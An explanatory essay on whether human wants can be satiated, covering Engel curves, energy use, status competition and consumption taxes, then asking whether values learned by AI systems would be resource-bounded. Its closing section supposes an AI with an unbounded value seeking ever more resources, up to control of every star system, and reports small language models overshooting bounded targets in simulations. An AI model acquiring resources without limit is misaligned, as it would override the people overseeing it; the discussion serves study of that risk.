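Economists use Engel curves to show how spending on a good changes with income. They are named after the statistician Ernst Engel, who found in 1857 that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on food. If food purchases rise with income as slowly as Groom and Maddison found in Britain, a household that spent 20 percent of its income on food would spend about 13 percent after its income doubled.

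As food takes a smaller share of income, spending on other goods must rise faster than income, unless people save the difference or choose to earn less. Total spending can keep growing even if demand for every existing good eventually levels off, as long as people keep finding new goods to buy. Better versions of old goods have the same effect. People can eat only so much, but they can move from cheap bread to restaurant meals, so their spending on food may keep rising long after the quantity they eat has stopped rising.

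Whether a want seems satiated also depends on how broadly researchers define it. British candle use declined once gas became available, while total light use rose sharply. A study of candles alone would have suggested that the want for light was satiated. The surveys that counted ten household goods had a similar weakness.

Flattening Engel curves are good evidence for Marshall's view that each separate want has a limit. Rising total spending shows that people find other uses for their money, but not how much they gain from them. People may do some of this spending to compete for status, for example by buying larger houses.

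### Spending and physical resources

Spending, energy use and the amount consumed can give very different measures of the same want. If two collectors bid up the price of an old painting, spending rises but the painting takes no more resources to make. People can also spend less while using more. Between 1900 and 2000, Britons' spending on light fell by about half, while the amount they used rose at least 50-fold. By Tsao and colleagues' estimates, the energy used for lighting rose about two and a half times per person.

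Total energy use has grown despite greater efficiency. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world economy has grown 14-fold over the past 75 years and energy demand six-fold. The world therefore uses less than half as much energy per unit of output as it did then, but energy use per person has risen by about 80 percent.

### Energy use and well-being

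Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Human well-being and per capita energy use*, looked for a level of energy use above which countries' best results stop improving. They used nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply and air quality. Eight improved steeply and then levelled off at 10 to 75 gigajoules per person per year (a gigajoule is roughly the energy in 30 litres of petrol). Air quality kept improving up to 125 gigajoules.

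These levels are low by the standards of rich countries. Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022) gives 2018 averages of 79 gigajoules per person for the world and 284 for the United States. Jackson and colleagues calculated that 79 gigajoules per person could in principle let everyone reach at least 95 percent of the best result on every measure, if nothing else held people back.

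That condition matters because the study compared the best results at each level of energy use, not the average ones. Suppose that among countries using 75 gigajoules per person, life expectancy is 83 years in the best country and 74 on average, while among those using 200 gigajoules it is 83 in the best and 80 on average. The best result has levelled off, but average life expectancy is still six years higher in the high-energy countries. The study shows that people can live long and fairly happy lives with moderate amounts of energy, but most countries might still benefit from using more.

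Several of the measures also have built-in limits. Infant mortality cannot fall below zero, and access to electricity cannot exceed 100 percent, whether or not people would benefit from using more electricity. Happiness bears more directly on satiation, but happiness surveys also use scales with a maximum score.

The plateau may also move. *Behind the Paper* describes a study of the raw materials needed for everything a country consumes, including its imports. As material use rises, countries' scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, climb steeply and then flatten. But the point at which the gains begin to shrink has risen over the years, and the researchers suggest rising expectations as one possible reason. Because they fitted a type of curve that always levels off, the shift is more informative than the plateau.

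### Energy use in rich countries today

National energy statistics leave out the energy that other countries use to make imported goods. Our World in Data's *How much energy do countries consume when we take offshoring into account?* (2021) finds that allowing for trade adds around 10 to 15 percent on average to energy use in the United States and in Western and Southern Europe. German energy use has been fairly flat even after this adjustment, so Germans did not hold it down just by importing more energy-intensive goods.

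*Synthetic biology for sustainable abundance* puts energy use per person at 50 percent of the American level in Japan and 37 percent in the United Kingdom. With 10 to 15 percent added to the 2018 American figure for trade, this suggests roughly 320 gigajoules per person in the United States and 120 in the United Kingdom. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) gives much higher figures for 2012, at 255 gigajoules for the United Kingdom and 91 percent more for the United States. The methods evidently differ, but both sets of figures put both countries well above Jackson and colleagues' 75 gigajoules.

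Estimates of how much energy people need vary just as widely, partly because they assume different standards of living. *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland and the space for affluence* cites estimates of 10 to 30 gigajoules for a decent life, counting only energy delivered to users. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* estimates 165 gigajoules for a more comfortable "good life", including the energy needed to produce goods.

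People in rich countries are still finding uses for energy. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that energy use in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by 1.1 percent in 2025, largely because of the United States. The Energy Institute names electric vehicles, data centres and AI among the new sources of electricity demand. Energy for Growth Hub finds no rich country that uses little electricity. Prosperity may require a lot of electricity, or rich people may buy more of it because they can afford to.

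### If energy were nearly free

Nobody has observed how people behave when energy of every kind is nearly free. Light comes closest, since Britons spent only about 0.2 percent of their incomes on it in 2000, but heating a large house or flying across the world is still expensive. Very cheap energy could also lead to uses that nobody considers at today's prices.

The history of lighting shows that forecasts based on existing uses can fail badly. In 1830, British light use rose less than in proportion to income, as it does now. An economist might have concluded that people would soon have enough light, just before gas and kerosene changed what they could do after dark. One sign against this conclusion was that a 10 percent price cut went with about 12 percent more light. By 2000 the response to price was half as strong, which makes it more likely that Britons were approaching saturation, at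 least for the uses of light they knew.

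## Goods valued for rank: housing, pay and status

The value of many goods depends partly on what other people have, unlike that of a lamp, which lights a room equally well whatever lamps the neighbours own. Keynes thought that the need for goods valued by comparison might be insatiable. If so, people could keep wanting more long after they had enough light, food and warmth.

In his classic *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people buy expensive things partly to show others that they are rich, which he called conspicuous consumption. He thought that because everyone wants more than everyone else, "no general increase of the community's wealth" could come close to satiating this desire. He also described conspicuous leisure, in which rich people show that they can afford not to work. People can therefore compete for status without using more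 goods.

Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, or that get worse as more people use them. Examples include quiet lakeside plots, senior jobs and degrees that set an applicant apart. Economic growth can provide more cars, but it cannot give everyone a senior job. Hirsch compared the competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. He expected people to spend more of their income on this competition as they grew richer.

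The economist Robert Frank has used the idea since the 1980s to explain ordinary spending. Parents want good schools, for example, and in the United States good schools tend to be in expensive neighbourhoods. Each family can improve its children's chances by paying more for a house. If all families do so, house prices rise and half of the children still go to schools in the bottom half. Frank calls this a positional arms race. Parents can be drawn into it simply because getting a good school depends on outbidding other families, even if they aren't envious and don't want to show off.

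### A model of relative consumption

In a simple model, a person's utility depends on their own consumption, c, and on average consumption, C:

u = (1 − γ) ln c + γ ln(c/C).

The degree of positionality, γ, is 0 if people care only about how much they have and 1 if they care only about how much they have compared with the average.

Suppose three families spend $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000 a year, and then all double their spending. The average rises from $60,000 to $120,000. The poorest family still spends half the average and the richest one and a half times the average, and nobody has changed rank. The table shows how much a family in a large population gains or loses when spending doubles.

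| Degree of positionality (γ) | Only this family doubles | Everyone doubles | Everyone else doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.69 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

If only one family doubles its spending, it gains the same amount in every row, so its reasons to earn and spend are as strong when γ is 1 as when γ is 0. When γ is 1, no family is satiated, even though the population as a whole gains nothing from growing richer.

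Comparing rich and poor people in a single year cannot reveal γ either, because they all face the same average income. The linear-log pattern would have the same slope whatever the value of γ. If γ were close to 1, growth would barely raise satisfaction even though richer people were more satisfied than poorer ones, as in the Easterlin paradox.

### Choices between imaginary worlds

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway measured concern for rank by asking 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would have given up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

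In the model, someone with a γ of one-third likes the two worlds equally, since ln(100/50) / ln(200/25) = 1/3. An even split therefore puts the typical γ at around one-third, and does not mean that half of the participants cared only about being ahead. People with a γ of one-third would still get two-thirds of the usual benefit from growth.

Respondents cared most about how they compared with others in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that he expected people to judge visible things by comparison, so "Clothespins don't matter" but cars do. He also said that people seemed to prefer being smarter than others to having everyone become smarter.

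Later surveys found a similar pattern, but with smaller differences between goods. In 2005, Francisco Alpizar, Fredrik Carlsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman found that Costa Rican students cared about relative position even for vacations and insurance, and about the absolute amount even for cars and houses. Two years later, Carlsson and colleagues found in a random sample of Swedes that income and cars were highly positional, car safety was much less so, and leisure was possibly not positional at all.

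All of these choices were hypothetical. Participants may also have found it hard to accept that prices would be the same in a world where everyone else earned eight times as much. In reality, someone who earned less than everyone else would be outbid for houses near good schools, so participants might have chosen the higher rank for what it could buy. The results would then overstate how much people care about rank for its own sake. But participants may also have hidden competitive feelings because they look bad, which would make the results understate it.

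### Norway's tax records

In 2001, Norway's tax records became easy to search online, which provided a test with real incomes. People could look up what their neighbours and colleagues earned. If people care about how their income compares with others', this should have made richer people happier and poorer people less happy, even though it didn't alter anyone's income.

In 2001, Norway's tax records became easy to search online, so people could look up each other's incomes. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people then grew by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. To check that the online records caused the change, he compared people with better and worse internet access and used Germany as a comparison country.

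If the happiness gap rose from 1 to 1.29 after the change, the extra visibility accounts for about 22 percent of the later gap. Comparisons probably account for more than that in total, because Norwegians could already judge one another's incomes from their jobs, houses and cars. The effect may also come from how people treated one another once they knew each other's incomes. Either way, part of the link between income and well-being depends on other people, and that part would not grow if everyone became richer.

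### Lottery winners' neighbours

Each week, the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders there. A postcode contains 19 households on average. In a typical winning postcode, about a third of households win, and the prize is worth about eight months' income, according to *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* by Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues. The other households' incomes do not change, so researchers can see how people respond when their neighbours suddenly become richer.

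In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, published in 2011, Kuhn and colleagues found that winners increased their spending mainly on cars and other durable goods. Most of those who won a BMW sold it or took cash. Among people who had not bought tickets, those living next door to winners had significantly higher car consumption. The study's 2008 version, *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, also reports an effect on exterior home renovations.

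Cars and house fronts are visible from the street, which is consistent with neighbours wanting to keep up. But neighbours could also have learned about a car by seeing it or talking to its owner. The happiness results do not favour either explanation. Six months after the draw, the survey found no loss of happiness among neighbours. But it also found no gain among the winners, who had received eight months' income, so it was unlikely to detect a smaller loss among their neighbours.

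### Large new houses

Bellet (2019), in *The McMansion Effect*, combined three decades of surveys of American homeowners with the locations of three million suburban houses. ("McMansion" is a mocking name for a very large new suburban house.) Owners became less satisfied with their own homes after builders put up very large ones in the area. The effect depended on the large houses being easy to see. Bellet used changes after people had moved in, so the result does not simply reflect who chooses to live near large houses.

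He looked closely at homes larger than at least 90 percent of those in the neighbourhood. According to press coverage of a draft, quoted in *Looking at "The McMansion Effect"* (2019), if these homes became 10 percent bigger, the neighbours would be less pleased with their own homes unless those also grew by 10 percent. In the model, this would put γ close to 1 for house size, with people comparing their homes to the largest nearby instead of the average.

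This effect is large, but it concerns only owners' satisfaction with their houses. They did not become less satisfied with their neighbourhoods, and a person can be disappointed with their house without being much less satisfied with life. Bellet, quoted in Route Fifty's *Are McMansions Making Everyone Unhappy?* (2019), said that areas with very large houses may have better schools, which could raise satisfaction in the long run.

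People also seem to compare only upwards. In a summary for LSE, Bellet writes that living among smaller houses had no significant effect on people's satisfaction with their own. This differs from the simple model, in which owners gain whenever others have less. If people compare only upwards, the owner of the largest house nearby gains nothing by pulling further ahead, and wants a bigger house for rank only when someone threatens to overtake them.

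Competition for rank still affects what people buy. Owners exposed to new large houses tended to enlarge their own homes and take on more mortgage debt. Erasmus School of Economics' *Bigger isn't always better* describes homeowners who regret an extension when an even larger house is built. Competing for rank through housing uses land, materials and energy.

### A platinum credit card

A large house offers space as well as status, and few studies can separate the two. *Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) separated status from practical benefits in an experiment with an Indonesian bank. New customers needed an income of about $35,500 a year for the bank's platinum credit card, compared with about $4,260 for its gold card. The researchers randomly offered 835 gold-card customers either an upgrade to the platinum card or the same benefits on a plain-looking card at the same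 price.

Twenty-one percent accepted the platinum card and 13.7 percent accepted the plain one, so the card's appearance accounted for about a third of demand for the platinum card. A second call offering a 25 percent discount to customers who had turned down the plain card raised acceptance by only 3.7 percentage points. Most customers offered either card refused it, so the experiment shows only that some people will pay for status.

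Spending records from a larger group of customers suggest that people wanted the card to show their status. Platinum customers were more likely to use it in bars and restaurants, where others could see it, even though they did not eat out more often. In restaurants, 48 percent of them gave up discounts or cash back they could have had with another card.

In another experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues offered 93 platinum customers a more expensive "diamond" card with the same functions. Among those who were also told that the bank had lowered the income requirement for platinum, 41 percent accepted, compared with 22 percent of the others. This is the clearest example in these studies of one person's purchase reducing the value of another's. However, the difference is only just statistically significant because the sample was so small.

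The researchers also tested whether people who feel better about themselves need status goods less, by asking some participants to describe an event that had made them proud. Among 167 bank customers, the effect on demand for the platinum card was too uncertain to interpret. In an online experiment with 405 people, those who had described such an event were less keen on gift certificates for luxury clothes. If the result holds up, people can satisfy some of the desire behind status goods without buying anything.

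### Whether people can have enough status

Psychologists usually define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviewed the research and concluded that it is, because well-being, self-esteem and health all appear to depend on status. This leaves open whether people want only to be respected or to be respected more than others. Everyone could have enough respect in the first case but not in the second.

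Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tested this with 226 students in groups of five. The students rated one another and then received made-up results. Each was told that the group had rated their status either 6 or 4 out of 7, and that the other members had averaged either 6 or 4. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their mood, life satisfaction and self-esteem.

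Students felt better when their own status was high, and also when others' status was low. Those in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than those in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth concluded from this that the students did not care at all about their absolute status. But that comparison involved only about 113 students, so it could have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. A student who saw that everyone had a 6 may also have decided that the group rated generously and that a 6 was therefore no sign of special respect.

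In a second study, 715 Americans chose online between two groups. In the first, the participant's status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In the second, everyone else's would average 4, and the participant's would be between 3.33 and 5, depending on the version. When the participant's status in the second group was 4.08, the level at which someone with a γ of one-half would like the two groups equally, 53 percent chose the second. Across all versions, the average γ was 0.52.

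Some of these answers do not fit the model. When the participant's own status would be 5 in both groups, a quarter chose the group in which others ranked above them. When the second group offered the same ratio to others but a lower status, 27 percent chose it. Careless answers could explain both results. If half of the participants had chosen at random, about a quarter would have made each of these choices, but the average γ among the rest would still be about 0.55. The finding that people care about both absolute and relative status would therefore still hold.

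None of this shows whether people want less status once they have plenty, a question Cameron Anderson, Angus Hildreth and Daron Sharps studied in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (2020). People with high status in their groups wanted status more than people with low status did, and so did people randomly assigned to a high-status position. High-status people wanted it more partly because they were more confident of gaining or keeping it. In the Bimboola experiments, published in *The more you have, the more you want?* (2020), people assigned to the wealthy group also expressed a stronger desire for status.

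Satiation would produce the opposite of these findings, at least in the short run. But as with questions about wealth, people who already have a prestigious position may say they would like one because they want to keep it. Confidence also matters, since people with little hope of respect may say they do not want it, just as some people seem to stop wanting goods they cannot afford.

People who want to rise no further may still have to keep competing to hold their position if rivals are catching up. *For Narcissists, Social Status Overshadows All*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a theory of narcissism in which people can satisfy the desire for status only briefly, because hierarchies keep changing. If the ranking were fixed, the person at the top could have enough.

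### How much competition for rank can absorb

Only one person can be first, so what someone must give up for first place depends on what rivals will give up for it. Concern for rank does not necessarily make demand for resources unlimited, but the isoelastic function shows when it could.

Suppose that holding a certain rank adds a fixed amount to a person's utility, and that someone with an income of 1 would pay at most 9 percent of that income for it. The table shows the largest share of income a person would pay for the same rank at higher incomes, for two values of ε, the elasticity of marginal utility of other consumption.

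| Income | Largest share if ε = 1 | Largest share if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 99% |

In both columns, the amount a person would pay grows without limit as income rises. With ε = 2, it also takes up almost all of their income, because more of other goods soon adds little benefit. People who are close to satiated with ordinary goods may therefore spend more on rank. The very rich keep most of their wealth and might hold some of it for rank, though their saving has several other possible explanations.

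This reasoning assumes that a place is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, and that it goes to whoever spends the most. It also applies to money, not physical resources. Two families who bid up the price of a lakeside plot use no more land or materials, but two who compete by building larger houses use more of both.

Some marks of rank are very cheap to produce. The platinum card was a piece of dark purple plastic with a word printed on it, and the bank charged $43 a year for it, plus a monthly fee based on the credit limit. It could signal wealth because most people did not qualify for it. A title, medal or exam result can also mark rank while using few resources. But a marker works only if others recognise it. Outside high-end malls in Jakarta, 93 of 113 people knew that the platinum card had a higher income requirement than the gold one. Across a broader range of markets,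 only 59 percent chose correctly, when guessing would have given 50 percent. People can recognise a mansion as a sign of wealth without being told, which may be one reason mansions are still built.

Respect need not depend on wealth. The Association for Psychological Science's *Respect Matters More Than Money for Happiness in Life* describes research by Anderson and others, which found that happiness was more closely related to respect and admiration from peers than to status based on money. Mahadevan and colleagues found a similar result for self-esteem in *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer*. These studies mostly compare different people, so the reason may be that happier or more confident people win more respect. Still, they suggest that respect from friends and colleagues can give people much of what they want from status, and kindness or skill may earn more of that respect than a large house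 does.

Splitting people into many groups also creates more top places. A city with a hundred chess clubs has a hundred club champions. Frank applied this idea to pay in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), arguing that the most productive workers in a firm accept less than they could earn elsewhere because they enjoy outranking their colleagues, while the least productive need extra pay to put up with low rank. This would explain why pay within firms often varies less than productivity. But firms may also narrow pay differences to avoid resentment or because they cannot measure each person's output well, so the pattern does not prove that workers accept lower pay for higher rank.

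Groups can only partly reduce competition, because people also rank the groups. The champion of a weak chess club may want to join a stronger one. Online records and social media can also widen comparisons, as online records did in Norway, where people could suddenly compare themselves with anyone in the country.

Social norms limit status-seeking as well. In *Be careful what you wish for*, Choi and Anderson (2024) asked employed people to rate randomly selected colleagues. Respondents gave slightly less respect and admiration to colleagues they thought wanted status more, mainly because those colleagues seemed less generous and more selfish. In later experiments, participants gave less status to an imaginary colleague who did good work out of a desire for status than to one who did similar work for other reasons. Choi and Anderson note that some small societies, including the Navajo and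 Zuni, keep people who openly want status out of positions of authority.

The effect among real colleagues was small, with standardised coefficients of −0.12 and −0.14 in two samples, so it would still allow plenty of competition. People can also escape the penalty by hiding their ambition, so they might avoid obvious displays without wanting status any less.

Rules can discourage comparisons directly. Since 2014, Norwegians have been able to see who has searched for their tax records. Perez-Truglia told the American Economic Association that this might discourage snooping on friends and still keep the benefits of open records. Limits on house size would prevent homeowners from outbuilding one another, but would also stop a large family from adding rooms it needed.

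### Frank's case for a consumption tax

Frank's preferred remedy is a tax on total spending. A family would report its income and how much it had saved, and pay tax on the difference, minus a large exemption. The rate would rise with spending, so a rich family would pay much more tax on the last dollar it spent than a family on a modest income.

Suppose two rich families each have $1 million for extending their houses, and the tax on further spending is 100 percent. Each can then build a $500,000 extension and pay $500,000 in tax, which gives the government $1 million to spend on something useful. If the families care only about whose house is bigger, neither is worse off. If they also care about the extra space, each is worse off, but less than if it alone had to cut back.

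In the model, when one family consumes more, it raises the average, and the resulting loss to others offsets a share γ of the family's gain. If people are otherwise alike and do not compare their leisure, a tax of γ/(1 − γ) on spending makes each family take this loss into account. The rate is 25 percent if γ is 0.2, 50 percent if γ is one-third, and 100 percent if γ is one-half. Uncertainty about γ therefore greatly affects the choice of rate, and the best estimates of γ come from hypothetical choices.

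Frank's argument for a tax also depends on people caring less about relative leisure than about relative consumption. If they cared about both equally, the two concerns would cancel out, so nobody would have a reason to overwork for rank and the model would imply no tax. The Swedish finding that leisure is hardly positional supports Frank on this point, but the Costa Rican finding that people also compare vacations weakens his case.

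His claim that people save too little because others cannot see their savings is more doubtful. Someone who saves today can spend more in the future, when rank may matter just as much. Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta showed in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure* (2009) that, under some conditions, a concern with relative consumption does not distort saving. In the model, this happens when γ is constant over time, because comparisons reduce the social value of present and future consumption in the same proportion. The tax could still be worthwhile if people work too much, but the argument about saving holds only if people care more about rank now than later.

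Another objection is that people would compete in other ways. If large houses become too expensive, the rich may try to outdo each other in wealth, political influence or their children's education. Whether that is an improvement depends on the new contest. Competition to give the most to hospitals would do some good, while competition for political power could be worse than competition over houses. A tax on all spending at least prevents people from switching from a taxed luxury to an untaxed one. The United States began taxing particular luxuries, including yachts, in 1991 and repealed most of these taxes two years later, after boatbuilders complained.

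Critics also ask whether governments should count the displeasure people feel at a neighbour's success. A government that did so might have to discourage anything that made others jealous, including good grades. Frank can answer that parents who bid for houses near good schools have a practical problem even if they feel no envy. That reply is strong for schools but weaker for credit cards, because customers there seem to be buying the status itself.

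## Whether values learned from humans would be bounded in resources

Developers train AI systems on text written by people and on people's judgements of which answers are better, so the systems may pick up some of what people value. Future systems could control far more resources than any person ever has. A system that had learned only wants that a modest fortune can meet would have little reason to take risks for more, but one that had also learned a value that can always use more resources might never have enough.

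### Resource-satiable values

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use the term "resource-satiable" for values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy, such as a decent income for everyone. They calculate that paying every person $40,000 a year would take 5 percent of world output once the economy was 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist has an insatiable value and could use every star within reach. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that those stars could support roughly 10^35 human lives.

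A very rich society could satisfy even weakly held values using little of its wealth, if those values are resource-satiable. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and only slightly about farm animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Once the country is rich enough, a planner who cares about animals at all will discourage it. The example assumes that extra money matters less to consumers as they grow richer. Otherwise the planner would give up as much by helping animals in a rich country as in a poor one.

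Bostrom and colleagues believe that most people's marginal utility falls fairly quickly with wealth, and plausibly with power too. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives. They rely on intuition for this and give no data on how people would choose.

### What people would do with the surplus

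If people want little for themselves, values learned from them might be largely bounded. In Bain and Bongiorno's lottery study, for example, the sums people chose for an ideal life were tiny compared with the resources of a galaxy.

Others also expect that private wants would take few resources to satisfy, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that once people have all they want for themselves, nearly everything left over would go to moral aims that can absorb any amount of resources, even if people cared about those aims only a little. A system that learned the full range of human values would then be insatiable.

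Some people doubt that private wants will run out. People in rich countries have many times the income of their ancestors but still spend most of it on themselves, their families and their friends. Competition for rank could also keep absorbing private spending.

### A budget with a small open-ended cause

A simple model shows why a weak moral aim might end up directing most resources. Suppose a person divides a budget between private comfort, x, and an open-ended cause, y, to maximise

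0.99(1 − e^(−x)) + 0.00001y.

Spending on comfort can never add more than 0.99 to this person's utility. The first unit provides 63 percent of that, and the first three together provide 95 percent. Each unit given to the cause adds only 0.00001, no matter how much the person has already given.

The first dollar adds about 99,000 times as much utility when spent on comfort as when given to the cause. The marginal utility of comfort is 0.99e^(−x) after x units, so it falls by almost two-thirds with each unit. It equals the cause's marginal utility, 0.00001, when e^x = 99,000, or x ≈ 11.5. Every extra unit after that goes to the cause. If a unit is $50,000 a year, private spending stops rising at about $575,000 a year.

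| Budget | Spent on comfort | Given to the cause | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 11.5 | 88.5 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 9,988.5 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.5 | 999,988.5 | 99.999% |

The weight on the cause hardly matters unless it is zero. If it were 100,000 times smaller, private spending would still stop, at 23 units instead of 11.5. With a budget of 10,000 units, the cause gets 99.9 percent of the spending but provides only 9 percent of the person's utility.

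This person is never satiated with comfort, because more of it always adds something. They stop spending on it because they have a better use for the money. Someone without a better use would keep spending everything on comfort, however little it added.

### How quickly each benefit falls

The result depends on the marginal utility of comfort falling much faster than that of the cause. In the example it falls exponentially, far faster than in the isoelastic formula economists usually fit to human data. The table shows how much a person with a budget of one million units would give under other assumptions. The weights are still 0.99 and 0.00001, and ε is the elasticity of marginal utility for comfort.

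| Marginal utility of comfort | Share given if the cause is linear | Share given if the cause is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Falls exponentially | 99.999% | 99.997% |
| ε = 2 | 99.97% | 73% |
| ε = 1 | 90% | 0.001% |

If the cause is linear, meaning that every unit counts as much as the last, it eventually receives almost all of the budget in all three cases. But with ε = 1, private spending stops growing only at 99,000 units, or about $5 billion a year in the example above. If comfort and the cause are both logarithmic, the person spends about 99,000 times as much on comfort as on the cause at every budget, so the cause never receives most of the money.

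Since most estimates of ε in humans lie between 1 and 2, whether values learned from humans would be bounded depends largely on whether people's moral aims are linear in resources. Many are not. Someone who wants to end malaria needs no more money for that purpose once the disease is gone. People's willingness to pay for charitable work also often depends little on how much good it would do.

### Bounded and unbounded moral views

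In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues that the future could be wonderful by today's standards and still achieve only a small part of what is possible. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in the series, examines which moral views imply this and how plausible they are, but does not count how many people hold them.

On a linear view, a future with twice the resources can be twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The view also implies that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical, and that this is one reason to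 think value has an upper bound.

Even if values are bounded, a small share of resources may not be enough to satisfy them. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve relating resources to value is almost straight even if it flattens overall, so twice the resources would do about twice as much good.

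The bound might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. If that bound is low enough, a flourishing society in one solar system could achieve most of the possible value. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to count good and bad things separately, with a limit on each, which creates another difficulty. Suppose one star system full of good lives gets halfway to the upper limit, and one full of bad lives gets halfway to the lower limit. If people settled 10^22 star systems and one was bad, it would cancel half of the greatest possible good.

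A system with this view would need few resources to create good lives, but it might seek control over every star system to prevent bad ones, so bounded utility does not guarantee modest demands.

If good outcomes can instead offset bad ones before the limit applies, a future with some bad in it can still be close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view implausible too. It implies that a million galaxies of misery, balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would be no better than extinction, but that adding one utopian solar system would make the whole future mostly great. They conclude that most of the possible value is easy to achieve only on a narrow range of views.

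Their conclusion is more useful for deciding what would be best than for predicting what an AI system would learn. A system trained on human data may pick up common moral intuitions even if they don't form a defensible theory. Most people would probably take the guaranteed utopia over a 0.001 percent chance of something far better, which suggests that their moral preferences are bounded or close to it. But training data also include writing by people with linear views, and the budget example shows that a small weight on such a view could be enough.

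### Learning and combining values

An AI system would find it hard to learn from people's spending whether they have an open-ended cause. With fewer than 11.5 units, the person in the example gives nothing, just like someone who cares only about comfort. The system could not tell these two people apart from their spending, though with a million units each they would use almost all of their money differently. What people write about their ideals could help, but it may not make clear whether they would support a cause without limit or only until the most obvious problems were solved.

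The outcome also depends on how a system combines different people's values. Suppose 999 people want only comfort and one also has the linear cause. A system that maximises the sum of their utilities would give each person 11.5 units for comfort and everything else to the cause. If each person controlled an equal share instead, the cause would get less than 0.1 percent. If a second person had a different linear cause with twice the weight, the system that maximises the sum would give that cause everything left after comfort and the first cause nothing.

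Someone who is unsure which moral view is right faces a similar problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who gives equal credence to one unbounded view and two bounded ones. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1 on every view, a solar-system utopia might be worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view. The utopia's average value is about 0.53, so the person would prefer a guaranteed utopia to a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction, which is worth 0.5.

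But if the best future is always assigned a value of 1, discovering that more galaxies are within reach makes each galaxy count for less on the unbounded view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it absurd that such a discovery should make the view less important in choices whose effects have not changed. The methods they find most plausible give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures, so a person who thinks value is probably bounded could still end up acting mostly on the possibility that it is unbounded.

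### Language models with bounded targets

A system may understand that its goal has a limit and still fail to respect it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this with simple text simulations. It tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024 that are several generations out of date. Each model played each simulation ten times, with 100 turns per run.

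In one simulation, two language models had to keep a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both mostly succeeded. When they had to manage two independent quantities, they often did well at first and then pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini finished almost 11,000 above a target of 100. The simulation rewarded consumption itself, which may have encouraged overshooting, but the penalties for overshooting were much larger. On turn 99 of that run, the model gained 325 points for consuming and lost about 110,000 for being too far above the target.

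Another simulation had no targets but gave diminishing returns. Each turn, the model could divide up to ten units between two totals, and each further unit on a total earned less than the one before. Dividing the units evenly was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split them roughly evenly for a few turns, then put all ten into one total from turn 11 on. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. With 615 in each, it would have earned about a third more, not counting the penalty for imbalance. Telling the models to balance the two totals helped but did not prevent such failures.

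Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own earlier moves, or fallen back on maximising when uncertain. A third possibility is that developers add different rewards together in training. If neither of two added rewards has diminishing returns, putting everything into the one that yields more is often best, and a model might learn this as a habit. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

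Pihlakas and Kuriakose also do not report how often the failures occurred, and some runs went well throughout. The simulations tested whether models could follow instructions about limits, not what the models value. The results are best read as a warning that a model can behave as if its goal were bounded for dozens of turns and then stop doing so, though newer models may do better.

### Models' choices between gambles

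More recent studies have measured how cautious language models are with money. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with equal chances of paying 50 percent less or 50 percent more than its average payout. The average payout ranged from $10 to $10 million, so the largest gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million.

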